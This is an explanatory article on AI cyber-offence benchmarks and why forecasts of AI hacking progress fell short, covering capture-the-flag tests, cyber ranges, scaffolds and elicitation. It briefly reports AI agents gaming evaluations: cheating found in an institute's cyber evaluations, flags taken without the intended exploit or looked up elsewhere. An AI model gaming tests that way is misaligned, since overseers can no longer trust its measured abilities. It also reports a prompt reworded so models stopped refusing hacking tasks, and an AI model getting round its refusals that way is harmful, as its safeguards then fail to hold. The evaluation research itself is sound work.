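# Why forecasts of AI hacking ability came in too low, and what that teaches about forecasting

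## How hacking ability is measured and what counts as a missed forecast

Since 2023, companies, universities and governments have tested how well AI systems can break into computers, and forecasters have tried to predict how fast that ability would grow. Most published predictions were too low. In a survey that closed in January 2025, the median forecaster expected the best AI system to score 62% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, by the end of that year. The actual score was 82%, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

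Whether twenty points is a lot depends on what a hacker must do to solve such puzzles and how testers arrive at a figure like 82%.

### Flaws, exploits and zero-days

Every large program contains mistakes. Most just annoy people, but some let a stranger do what the program's makers meant to forbid, such as reading another customer's messages. A mistake of that kind is called a vulnerability, and a working way to take advantage of it is called an exploit. After someone finds a vulnerability, exploiting it takes further skill and may turn out to be impossible.

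A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so they have had zero days to repair it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits "a previously unknown hardware, firmware, or software vulnerability". Zero-days are useful for testing AI models because nobody has published the answer. The puzzles in *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) come from competitions whose organisers released detailed solutions, which may be in the training data of later models. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, gave this risk as a main reason for moving their tests at the AI company Anthropic from known flaws to undiscovered ones.

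Finding a flaw (vulnerability discovery) and turning it into an attack (exploit development) are separate skills, and a model can have one without the other. Anthropic's testers used Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to find more than 500 zero-days in open-source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). But Carlini and colleagues reported that the same model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits. They repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and got 181 working exploits. A forecaster who tracked only the number of discovered flaws would have learned very little about either exploit count.

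Tests can blur the distinction too. Many older ones required only a "proof of concept", an input that triggers the flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an input shows that a bug is reachable, but not that an attacker could do harm with it.

### Puzzles and simulated networks

Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), security puzzles in which the player exploits a planted flaw to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. For example, a puzzle's author might build a website for an imaginary bakery, put the flag "sourdough-4417" on a private page, and leave a mistake in the code that decides who may see that page. The player, human or AI, is told that a flag exists and has to find the mistake, use it to open the page, and submit the flag.

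The puzzle leaves out much of what makes a real break-in hard. The player knows that a flaw exists and when the game is won, whereas a real intruder may have no clearer goal than finding something worth stealing. Nobody at the bakery is watching for suspicious activity. The puzzle also tests one skill in isolation. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models, makes this last point about even the hardest CTFs in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It says that real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks.

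A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an attacker must chain many steps together to reach a goal. For example, the network might belong to a fictional toy company, with a receptionist's computer, a shared file store and a locked database of next year's toys. The attacker starts at the receptionist's computer and must work through ten stages to reach the database, and the graders count the stages completed. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

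The toy company has no security staff to lock the receptionist's account after strange behaviour. AISI says its own early ranges also lacked active defenders, defensive tools, and any penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The attacker also starts inside the network. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) adds that most existing tests of this kind use small networks and fixed attack paths, so a route to the goal always exists. Test builders have begun to close these gaps. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares attackers on the same network with and without AI defenders, and the range in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route.

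### Where a score comes from

A score depends on six things: the model, the scaffold, the tools, the token budget, how many attempts the testers allow and what they count as success. The scaffold (also called a harness) is the software that gives the model its tools, its memory and a loop in which to act. The model proposes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model proposes the next. The tools usually include a command line and a way to run short programs. The token budget caps how much text the model may read and write during one attempt. A token is a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word.

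*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such arrangement, which AISI used for 71 CTF tasks. Each model made five independent attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It could submit answers repeatedly and was told whether it had succeeded, but not how close it was.

The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change its score. Pass@1 is the share of tasks it solves in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on every attempt, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@12 is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. Real gains are smaller, because a model solves some tasks every time and others never. Developers report different measures. Cybench scores are normally pass@1, while OpenAI has published pass@12 on its own CTF tasks, according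 to the appendix to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

The organisers of the 2025 survey counted only scores from single attempts on a programming test because, as *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* explains, a working programmer generally has no hidden answer key against which to check five tries. This reasoning applies only partly to hacking, since an attacker can often see whether an exploit has worked and, if nobody has noticed, try again.

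The grading rule matters about as much. ExploitGym, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether models can build exploits for 898 known flaws. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags within the two-hour limit but used the intended flaw in only 157 of those cases. Its score is 25% if every flag counts and 17% if only those 157 do.

### Elicitation, and why a score is a lower bound

Elicitation means trying to get the best performance from a model after its training has finished. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, including better prompts, extra tools, scaffolds and picking the best of several answers. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. A forecaster who treats a new model's first score as its full ability may therefore start from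 an estimate that is far too low.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and what the same model achieves with better elicitation. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives a hypothetical example in which a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gap of 25 percentage points. AISI also measured the effect, and about 8% of its tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

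A published score is best read as a lower bound, because a model that has the ability to complete a task may still fail it. It may run out of tokens, lack a tool or lose track of its work in a clumsy scaffold. A genuine success, however, does show ability. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on the CTF tasks were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token cap, so even that generous budget did not reveal the limit of their ability.

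The bound holds only if the successes are genuine. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and memorised answers can also inflate a score. The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the test. A model may be considerably better at taking over undefended practice networks than its score indicates and still fail against a company with an alert security team.

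### Saturation and time horizons

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Each Cybench task is worth 2.5 points, so a model at 95% has two tasks left, and we would learn almost nothing about its ability from seeing it solve one more. Saturation can set in well below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks in CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 historical flaws, had descriptions too vague to work from. It put the highest achievable score at 95% and suspected that even this was too high.

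A time horizon avoids the ceiling, at least for a while, by measuring ability in human working time. Testers record or estimate how long each task takes an expert, fit a curve of the model's success rate against task length, and read off the length at which the model succeeds, say, 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection. The time horizon does not measure how long the model itself works.

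AISI had timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, so its task times are less precise than a figure in minutes suggests. Tasks from public competitions can also be measured by first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original contest.

The elicitation gap also affects time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the 80% horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the token budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million per task.

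### Three kinds of prediction, and how to measure a miss

Most predictions about AI hacking predict a score on a named test by a date, extend a past trend, or make a judgement about real attacks. A forecast is an undershoot if it turns out lower or later than what happened. The units for measuring an undershoot depend on what the forecaster predicted.

For a score on a named test, the obvious unit is percentage points, and the Cybench median was 20 too low. Points are a poor unit near the ends of the scale, though. Someone who forecasts 90% can undershoot by at most ten, however wrong they were about the pace of progress. Log-odds remove the floor and the ceiling. For a success rate p, the log-odds are

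ln(p / (1 − p)).

At 82%, the odds are 0.82/0.18, or 4.56, and their natural logarithm is 1.52. The forecast of 62% has log odds of 0.49, so the miss was 1.03. A twenty-point miss between 40% and 60% would be smaller, at 0.81, while one between 79% and 99% would be 3.27. That fits the intuition that cutting failures from 21 in a hundred to one in a hundred is a big change.

Many forecasters also give an interval, a low and a high figure between which they expect the result to fall with a stated probability. A result inside the interval is not a miss by the forecaster's own standard, even if it is far from the middle. In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI counted 130 valid 80% intervals for Cybench, and 70% of them contained the actual score of 82%. That is fewer than the forecasters' stated confidence implied, but a single question is weak evidence of overconfidence because all 130 intervals were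 tested against the same result.

Trends in hacking ability are usually summarised by the doubling time, which is how long it takes the time horizon of the best models to double. AISI estimated it at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and to about 94 minutes at the faster one.

An analyst can express a miss in months by finding the date at which the trend line would have reached a new model's result, then counting the months between that date and the model's actual arrival. Epoch AI did this with an index that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. That interval describes uncertainty about the size of the miss, and no forecaster had offered it in advance. A result ahead of trend is a failed forecast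 only for those who had extended the line to predict future results, and AISI states that its own fitted curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

Judgements about real attacks are the hardest to score. The headline wording of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is typical in giving neither a probability nor a date. We can check whether events went in the direction such a judgement stated and, if the author named a period, whether they came sooner, but we can't calculate how far off it was in points or months.

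Some judgements carry a probability. The median respondent to the 2025 survey gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its own models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium by the end of the year, and OpenAI did. One outcome cannot show that 60% was too low. That would take many such forecasts, to check whether events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. The result also depended on how OpenAI assessed its own models. Actual attacks also depend on what criminals choose to do and how quickly defenders repair their systems, and victims do not always report them. A judgement about attacks can therefore look too low or too high for reasons that have little to do with what the models can do.

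## Low first scores and what better scaffolds did to them, 2023 to mid-2025

The first public tests of AI hacking produced low scores, and the testers concluded that the models were not very good at hacking. Within months, other teams repeated some of these tests and scored far higher, in several cases with the same models. They had changed the scaffold, the prompt and the number of attempts, without retraining the models. The early scores were therefore a poor starting point for forecasts.

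### What the first testers concluded

*Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 puzzles from PicoCTF, a competition for high school students. The puzzles were easy enough that the researchers solved them in 3.5 minutes on average. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a command line and ten turns per puzzle, where a turn is one command and its output. It solved 40, all within four turns. When its first approach failed, it tended to repeat the same command with small changes. Yang and colleagues concluded that such agents have rudimentary security knowledge but "are not able to perform multi-step cybersecurity tasks out-of-the-box".

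Google's testers had a similar impression of their own models. According to the technical report *Gemini* (2023), the strongest versions solved various entry-level puzzles, but all of them struggled with puzzles that needed longer exploration and planning.

In April 2024, Meta published *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a suite of security tests, some of which measured exploitation. The researchers generated small programs at random, each with a planted flaw, so that no model could have memorised the answers. Some contained a buffer overflow, a flaw in which input too long for its allotted space spills into neighbouring memory. The model had to supply text that would change a number stored there. It earned half a point for changing the number and a full point for setting it to the required value. Most models scored zero, and the best, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 5%.

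Bhatt and colleagues wrote that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". They expected scores to rise as models got better at coding and reasoning, but even their judgement about the present depended on how they had posed the questions.

Cybench followed in August 2024 with much harder puzzles. The first human team to solve each one had taken between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours. Zhang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per puzzle, of up to 15 steps, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 (17.5%). Without hints, no model solved a puzzle that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes, but most attempts at the quicker puzzles succeeded.

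The eleven-minute limit was an unreliable starting point for a forecast because the agents worked under tight restrictions. They could read at most 6,000 tokens at a time, and their memory held only the original instructions and the last three steps. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version with hints, in which a series of smaller questions led towards the flag. With those hints, a fuller terminal and three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a puzzle with a first solve time of 2 hours and 3 minutes. Although the hints helped, the model could evidently carry out parts of much harder attacks than its unguided score suggested.

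### Project Naptime

Two months after Meta's paper, Glazunov and Brand (2024) redid its memory tests at Project Zero, the Google team that looks for security flaws in software. They found the original set-up "unrealistically difficult". Meta's testers had shown the model a whole program and asked for a single string that would break it. The model could not write out its reasoning or run the program to see what its string did. Human experts hardly ever work that way.

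Glazunov and Brand had been building their own scaffold, called Naptime, since mid-2023. It gave the model four tools: a browser for looking up parts of the code, a tool for running short Python scripts, which helped with exact calculations, a debugger that ran the target program and showed its internal state at chosen points, and a tool for submitting solutions, which the system checked automatically. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and the researchers ran up to 20 independent attempts per task.

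The scores on the buffer-overflow tests were:

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |

People usually quote this result as a rise from 5%, GPT-4 Turbo's score in Meta's paper, to 100%. As the table shows, extra attempts alone took GPT-4 Turbo to 20%, and all of those successes were half-point answers. The scaffold alone took it to 71%. With both, it reached 100% by the tenth attempt.

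The weaker models gained much less. GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as well with Meta's prompt as with Naptime, probably because it could not reliably string several tool calls together. Gemini 1.5 Flash was held back by its prompt. Meta's prompt never mentioned that the task required exploiting a flaw, and Glazunov and Brand at first left this out too. When they added one sentence stating the requirement, Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 26% to as much as 72%.

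Their other well-known result, a rise from 24% to 76% on "advanced memory corruption", is less impressive than it looks. The 24% was the top score in Meta's paper, where GPT-4 Turbo, the model that later reached 76%, scored 16%. Many of the generated programs could also be crashed in a very easy, unintended way. After Glazunov and Brand removed this flaw, GPT-4 Turbo scored 55% over 20 attempts with Naptime and 32% with Meta's prompt and a better crash detector. On a single attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime, at 22% against 27%.

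The two researchers wrote that the tools still needed substantial progress before they would matter in a security researcher's daily work, and they did not claim that Meta had missed a dangerous hacking ability. They worried that testers using such a restrictive method could overlook a breakthrough when one came.

### InterCode-CTF, from 40 puzzles to 81

Researchers retested the high-school puzzles several times. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81, a lower share than GPT-4's original 40 of 100. That September, the EnIGMA paper reported that its scaffold, which included interactive tools for hacking, had solved 72 of 100. Then *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from Palisade Research, reported 81 of 85, or 95%.

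The percentages are not quite comparable because Turtayev and colleagues left 15 puzzles out of their total. Twelve needed internet resources that were no longer available, two required looking at images, and one depended on a website that had changed. If we count all 15 as failures, Turtayev and colleagues still solved nine more puzzles than EnIGMA.

The improvement seems to have come from the scaffold rather than from a newer model. Turtayev and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, but they had also run several models in a close copy of the original scaffold. There, GPT-4o solved only 26 of the 85 puzzles in a single attempt, while GPT-4 solved 40. With ten attempts per puzzle, GPT-4o solved 43. In the improved scaffold, it solved 79 with five attempts, 36 more than it solved with ten attempts in the copy.

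The move from 43 to 79 is a shift of about 2.6 in log-odds, and the median forecast for Cybench in 2025 missed by 1.03. The comparison is rough because the tests are different, but it gives an idea of how far a scaffold can move a score without a change of model.

Turtayev and colleagues made only ordinary changes. The old scaffold had shown the model only its last five commands, with each output cut to 500 characters. Theirs showed the full history, with up to 3,500 characters per output. They installed programs that the models had kept trying to use, and required commands and answers in a fixed format. They also used ReAct, a well-known method in which the model writes a thought before each action. The best version added a planning step by OpenAI's o1-preview and allowed 30 turns.

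They then changed one feature of the best version at a time. Going back to 10 turns reduced the number of puzzles solved by four, removing the extra programs reduced it by three, and dropping the fixed format reduced it by eight, the most of any change to the scaffold. No single feature was indispensable, perhaps because a capable model can often work around one handicap, whereas the original scaffold had imposed many at once.

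### How a weak scaffold hides ability

In the bakery puzzle, a model might read the website's code and correctly suspect where the mistake is, but it would still have to act on that suspicion to get the flag.

A model may lack a tool it needs. If the scaffold lets it read files but not contact the website, it can't act on a correct idea. Sometimes a model needs a tool even to understand the problem. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, explain that some kinds of puzzle were long difficult for language models because they used compiled programs, which consist of machine code. Once scaffolds let models run software that translates machine code back into something readable, the models' ordinary skill with code was enough for many of these puzzles.

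The model may also have no chance to test a guess. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. If it has to write out all ten without seeing any results, it succeeds 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or 11%. If it can see when a step has failed and retry that step once, each step succeeds 96% of the time, and the same model completes the whole solution 0.96¹⁰ of the time, or 66%. *InterCode* (2023), the paper on the original InterCode software, had already noted that neither people nor agents can usually solve a CTF puzzle in one try, but Meta's testers still asked for the final answer without letting the model see any results first.

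Turtayev and colleagues read the records of their early runs and found that agents had often discovered the flag but run out of turns before submitting it. The results didn't distinguish these agents from ones that had made no progress. Short memory can also lower scores. In Cybench's scaffold, a password found at step 2 was no longer in the model's context by step 6 unless the model had copied it into its running notes.

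Testers have since loosened these limits a great deal. The evaluation in *Feyospace-v1* (2026) had no fixed turn limit, and its agent could hold 262,144 tokens in view, about 44 times as many as Cybench's agents could read. Some testers now use tight limits on purpose to make an old test hard again. *CT0* (2026) used Cybench to measure a small model, but the strongest models already solved over 80% of a 33-puzzle subset when given three attempts and hundreds of interactions. It therefore split all 40 puzzles into 171 subtasks and allowed one attempt at each on a small fixed budget, and the best score fell to 56%.

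Finally, the model may refuse. Developers train models to turn down requests for help with hacking, and a model may treat the test as such a request. Graders then record a failure, although the refusal shows only that the model was unwilling under that wording. A model that refuses one puzzle in five cannot score above 80%, however skilled it is. Zhang and colleagues got refusals with their first Cybench prompts. After they rewrote the prompt to say that the model was an expert taking part in a security challenge, refusals were rare and came only from two Claude models.

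### Paying outsiders to find better scaffolds

By early 2025 Palisade Research suspected that no single team, including its own, would find the best way to run a model. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, tried opening the job to anyone. They pointed to Naptime and InterCode-CTF as cases in which testers had badly underestimated models. (They attribute the original 40% on InterCode-CTF to GPT-4o, but Yang and colleagues had tested GPT-4.)

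The training company Hack The Box helped run AI tracks at two competitions in March 2025. The first, AI vs. Humans, lasted 48 hours and had 20 puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original code. The organisers offered $7,500 in prizes and made entry easier by choosing puzzles that an agent could solve on its own computer. Of the 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one puzzle. Six of those 158 were AI teams, which ran seven agents in total.

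The organisers had tested older puzzles on their own ReAct&Plan agent and aimed for a difficulty at which AI would solve about half. This was in effect a forecast, and it was far too low. Four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. The best ranked 20th, in the top 5% of registered teams. It was in the top 13% of teams that solved at least one puzzle, which is probably the fairer comparison because many registered teams may never have played. The ReAct&Plan agent itself solved 14. The forecast was therefore too low partly because the organisers misjudged how hard the puzzles were for Palisade's own agent, and partly because other scaffolds did better.

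The agents' designs support the case for a crowd less clearly than the final scores do. CAI, the 20th-placed agent, solved 19 puzzles using a custom scaffold that had taken about 500 hours to develop. One individual entrant also solved 19, after 17 hours of work. Palisade itself, one place behind CAI, solved 19 by giving suitable prompts to Claude Code, an off-the-shelf programming agent. On this test, a well-prompted ordinary product did almost as well as months of specialised work.

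The second competition, Cyber Apocalypse, had 62 puzzles of many kinds and 8,129 registered human teams. CAI solved 20 puzzles and came 859th, in roughly the top 10% of registered teams and the top 21% of those that solved at least one. Palisade's Claude Code agent solved five. The organisers explained that their scaffold could not interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the puzzles required. This limit cannot fully explain the low score, because about 20 puzzles needed no such connection. The same scaffold had almost tied for best a week earlier, but anyone who had tested only with it on these puzzles would have thought AI much weaker at them than it was.

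Petrov and Volkov also estimated a time horizon from the second competition, finding that AI agents had a 50% chance of solving puzzles that took the median human participant about an hour. This figure isn't directly comparable to Cybench's 11 minutes, which is the fastest team's time. A puzzle that takes a typical player an hour may take the best team a few minutes.

They argue for paying outsiders because different teams make different mistakes and a small prize attracts many attempts to do better. Organisers already run hundreds of CTF competitions a year, with fresh puzzles and human competitors to compare against, so adding an AI track would be cheap. Recruiting was harder than they expected. They invited nine companies that build hacking agents, and none accepted, although one came forward on its own. At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI was the only outside entrant. Using a crowd to guard against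 one team's blind spots seems sound to me, but the evidence for it comes mostly from one outsider at one event.

### Did the new scaffolds only fit the old tests?

A serious objection to the retests is that repeated work on the same puzzles may have raised the scores without much improving general hacking ability. Turtayev and colleagues spent weeks on one set of puzzles. They read the logs, fixed whatever had gone wrong, installed the missing programs, and reported the version that scored best.

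The models may also have seen some of the puzzles in training, and Turtayev and colleagues thought this was likely. The researchers became suspicious when an agent stuck on one puzzle produced the web address for another. They asked a model to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven of these were probably easy enough to answer at once. Nine guessed or remembered flags cannot account for a rise from 43 solved puzzles to 79. But this check would catch only memorised flags, and a model might have remembered how to solve a puzzle without remembering its flag.

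Later work strengthens the objection. *CTFusion* (2026) compares agents on NYU CTF Bench, a public collection of older university-level puzzles, with the same agents in five live competitions. With three attempts per puzzle, EnIGMA solved 16.3% of the old puzzles and 7.2% of the live ones. D-CIPHER, a rival scaffold, solved 12.6% and 5.3%. The live puzzles may have been harder, but familiarity with the old ones plausibly explains part of the gap. A captured flag also doesn't always mean the agent hacked anything. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traced 1,056 recovered flags and needed separate categories for flags that agents had looked up elsewhere and for those that appeared without any demonstrated exploit.

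The high scores on the old high-school puzzles were not just an artefact of tuning. The best evidence is that agents also did well on new puzzles, which nobody could have tuned for. The March 2025 competitions used new puzzles, and agents solved 19 of 20 in the first. Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions that year, all with new challenges. One was PicoCTF 2025, a new edition of the contest that had supplied the InterCode-CTF puzzles. Claude solved 32 of 41 puzzles there and finished in the top 3% of 10,460 teams. It progressed most slowly when a researcher pasted puzzles into a chat window, and did far better with direct access to a standard set of security tools.

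In November 2024, as Willison (2024) reported, Naptime's successor Big Sleep used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The maintainers fixed it before it reached a release. Unlike a benchmark problem, the flaw had no known answer to which the system could have been tuned. Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the models that had scored 1% on Meta's buffer-overflow tests under the original prompt.

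Harder competitions showed the limits of this ability. In April 2025 Claude solved no puzzles at PlaidCTF, where about 70% of teams also solved none, and none in the qualifying round for DEF CON's contest, one of the most difficult in the world. At a contest for technology companies in June, it solved 13 of 30 puzzles in the first hour and only two more over the next two days. Good scaffolds had shown that models could solve easy and intermediate puzzles quickly, but had not revealed expert-level skill.

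### How much harnesses still add in 2026

Scaffolds once mattered more than the choice of model on some tasks. In 2024, METR, which measures what AI agents can do, found that differences in elicitation had much larger effects than differences between model versions (cited in *Frontier Lag*, 2026).

The choice between two competent harnesses now seems to matter less for the strongest models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on software-engineering tasks, where GPT-4o had scored 23.2% in one harness and 38.8% in another. For newer Claude and Gemini models, the developers' own harnesses beat the best open ones by only 2 to 4 percentage points. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two commercial products with METR's default scaffolds, one of them a very simple ReAct loop, and found that the products did not lengthen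 the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a harness for testing network attacks, likewise cites reports that frontier models do well with minimal harnesses, while smaller models benefit from more structure on tasks that span several machines.

Scores on hacking tests still differ sizeably between harnesses. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) tested one model, alias2-mini, in four harnesses on 33 Cybench puzzles. The best harness solved 15, and the four together solved 17. When different harnesses shared their findings, the total rose to 19. That is 12 percentage points above the best single harness, though some of the gain presumably comes from having more agents at work on each puzzle.

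A harness that helps one model may not help another. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that D-CIPHER scored 19.0% on NYU CTF Bench and EnIGMA scored 13.5%, and credits D-CIPHER's lead to its division of work among three agents. The *CTFusion* tests put EnIGMA ahead on the same benchmark with other models. Zhang and colleagues noticed this in 2024, when a fuller terminal slightly raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on Cybench and lowered GPT-4o's.

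The largest recent scaffolding effect comes from a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough for a home computer. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline around this model that found all nine flaws planted in a test program. When they removed the pipeline's hand-built parts, including a search for suspicious code patterns and a library of ready-made exploits, the model could not trigger a crash for any of the nine. They conclude that much of the ability testers credit to a model comes from the system around it.

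In Naptime, the tools revealed a skill GPT-4 Turbo already had, whereas with the small model, people had written much of the skill into the software. Forecasters should care about this difference, even if a company worried about being attacked may not. A better model will not necessarily add much to a pipeline that already handles the hardest steps, while a weak scaffold can hide most of the progress from one model to the next.

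Developers still do not assume that their own harness shows everything a model can do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives results on 50 CTF puzzles from the testing company Irregular and adds that a stronger harness would likely have improved those results.

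## Three forecasts of one hacking test in 2025

Between November 2024 and April 2025, three groups predicted how AI systems would do on Cybench, the set of 40 puzzles on which the best model had scored 17.5% in August 2024. The website AI Digest collected estimates from hundreds of people. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), at the training programme MATS and the safety organisation Apollo Research, fitted curves to the results of earlier models. Dean (2025) extended a curve in *Security Forecast*, part of AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress from the AI Futures Project.

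The three forecasts covered the same test over almost the same period, so their methods are easier to compare than those of most forecasts. The comparison is still imperfect because their scoring rules differed.

| Forecast | Date | Method | Scoring rules | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | November 2024 to January 2025 | Median of individual estimates | Best published score, with up to ten attempts at no more than human cost | 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% in November 2025 (one attempt, 39 puzzles) |
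| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | Release date to chatbot rating to score | A simple scaffold (low) or the best public result (high) | 55% (low) or 66% (high) in January 2026; 90% (high) in December 2026 | 82% in November 2025; 93% in February 2026 (one attempt, 37 puzzles) |
| Dean | April 2025 | Logistic curve | Best model inside any company, with ten submissions at no more than human cost | 80% in December 2025; 100% in December 2026 | 82% in November 2025 for a released model; 100% by April 2026 (one attempt, 35 puzzles) |

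### The scores behind the outcomes

Claude Opus 4.5 achieved the 82% score. Anthropic reported it in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a new model. The testers ran 39 of the 40 puzzles, omitting one because of infrastructure and time constraints, and averaged the success rate over single attempts. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra noted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this comes to 32 of the 39 puzzles. Counting the missing puzzle as a failure would lower the score to 80%.

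The same model can have several Cybench scores, depending on who ran the test and how:

| Claude model | Released | Official leaderboard | Anthropic, one attempt | Anthropic, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 20% | – | 35.9% (ten) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% | 60% | 76.5% (ten) |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | – | 82%, later 79% and 89% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 93%, later 100% | 100% (thirty) |

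The leaderboard figures come from a copy of the leaderboard on the site TakeOverBench, and the ten-attempt figures come from Anthropic. Sonnet 4.5 scored 55%, 60% or 76.5%, depending on the measure. If it had been the best model of 2025, the survey's median forecast of 62% would have been too high by the first two measures and too low by the third.

Opus 4.5's score varied even among Anthropic's own tests. In February 2026, Anthropic rescored it on 37 puzzles and got 79%. When the company later cut the set built by Zhang and colleagues to 35 puzzles for its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.5 got 89%. Dropping two more puzzles would have raised its score only to about 84%, even if the model had failed both every time, so something else in the test presumably changed too. The survey median was 17, 20 or 27 points too low, depending on which of Anthropic's three results one uses.

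Cybench scores stopped being informative after about eighteen months. Opus 4.6 averaged 93% on single attempts and solved all 37 puzzles at least once in thirty tries. Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated and said it had expected this from the trajectory of earlier models. On the 35-puzzle version, both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 100%.

### What the survey respondents expected

AI Digest ran its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the answers, describes the 421 respondents as fairly junior. Of the 73% with some professional or academic experience in AI, four fifths had five years or less. Half of all respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would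 lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

These people were hardly sceptics, and their median forecast was good on most tests. It was 1.1 on a set of machine-learning problems where the best score was 1.13, and 40% on very hard mathematics where the best score was 40.7%. It was about 13 points too low on everyday computer tasks and somewhat too high on a programming test. The largest miss of the five was on Cybench.

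The survey gave respondents the best Cybench score so far, 35%, which is ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62 in log-odds. The median forecast was 0.49, a gain of 1.11, but the actual result was 1.52, a gain of 2.14. The median forecaster expected about half the progress that occurred. They expected the odds of solving a puzzle to triple, but the odds grew to about eight and a half times their starting value.

Anthropic's own results show how modest that expectation was. The single-attempt score rose from 60% for Sonnet 4.5 in September to 82% for Opus 4.5 in November. That gain of 1.11 between neighbouring releases was as large as the one the median forecaster had expected for the whole year. The two models belong to different product lines, however, so the gain isn't purely two months of progress.

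### Why the median was too low

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI guessed at two main mistakes from these explanations. Many people did not extend the existing trend and instead remarked that the puzzles seemed hard. The survey's background material may have encouraged this, since one of its two example puzzles had taken the fastest professional team 24 hours and 54 minutes, though the other had taken five minutes. It is not obvious how to turn an impression that a puzzle is hard into a figure like 62%.

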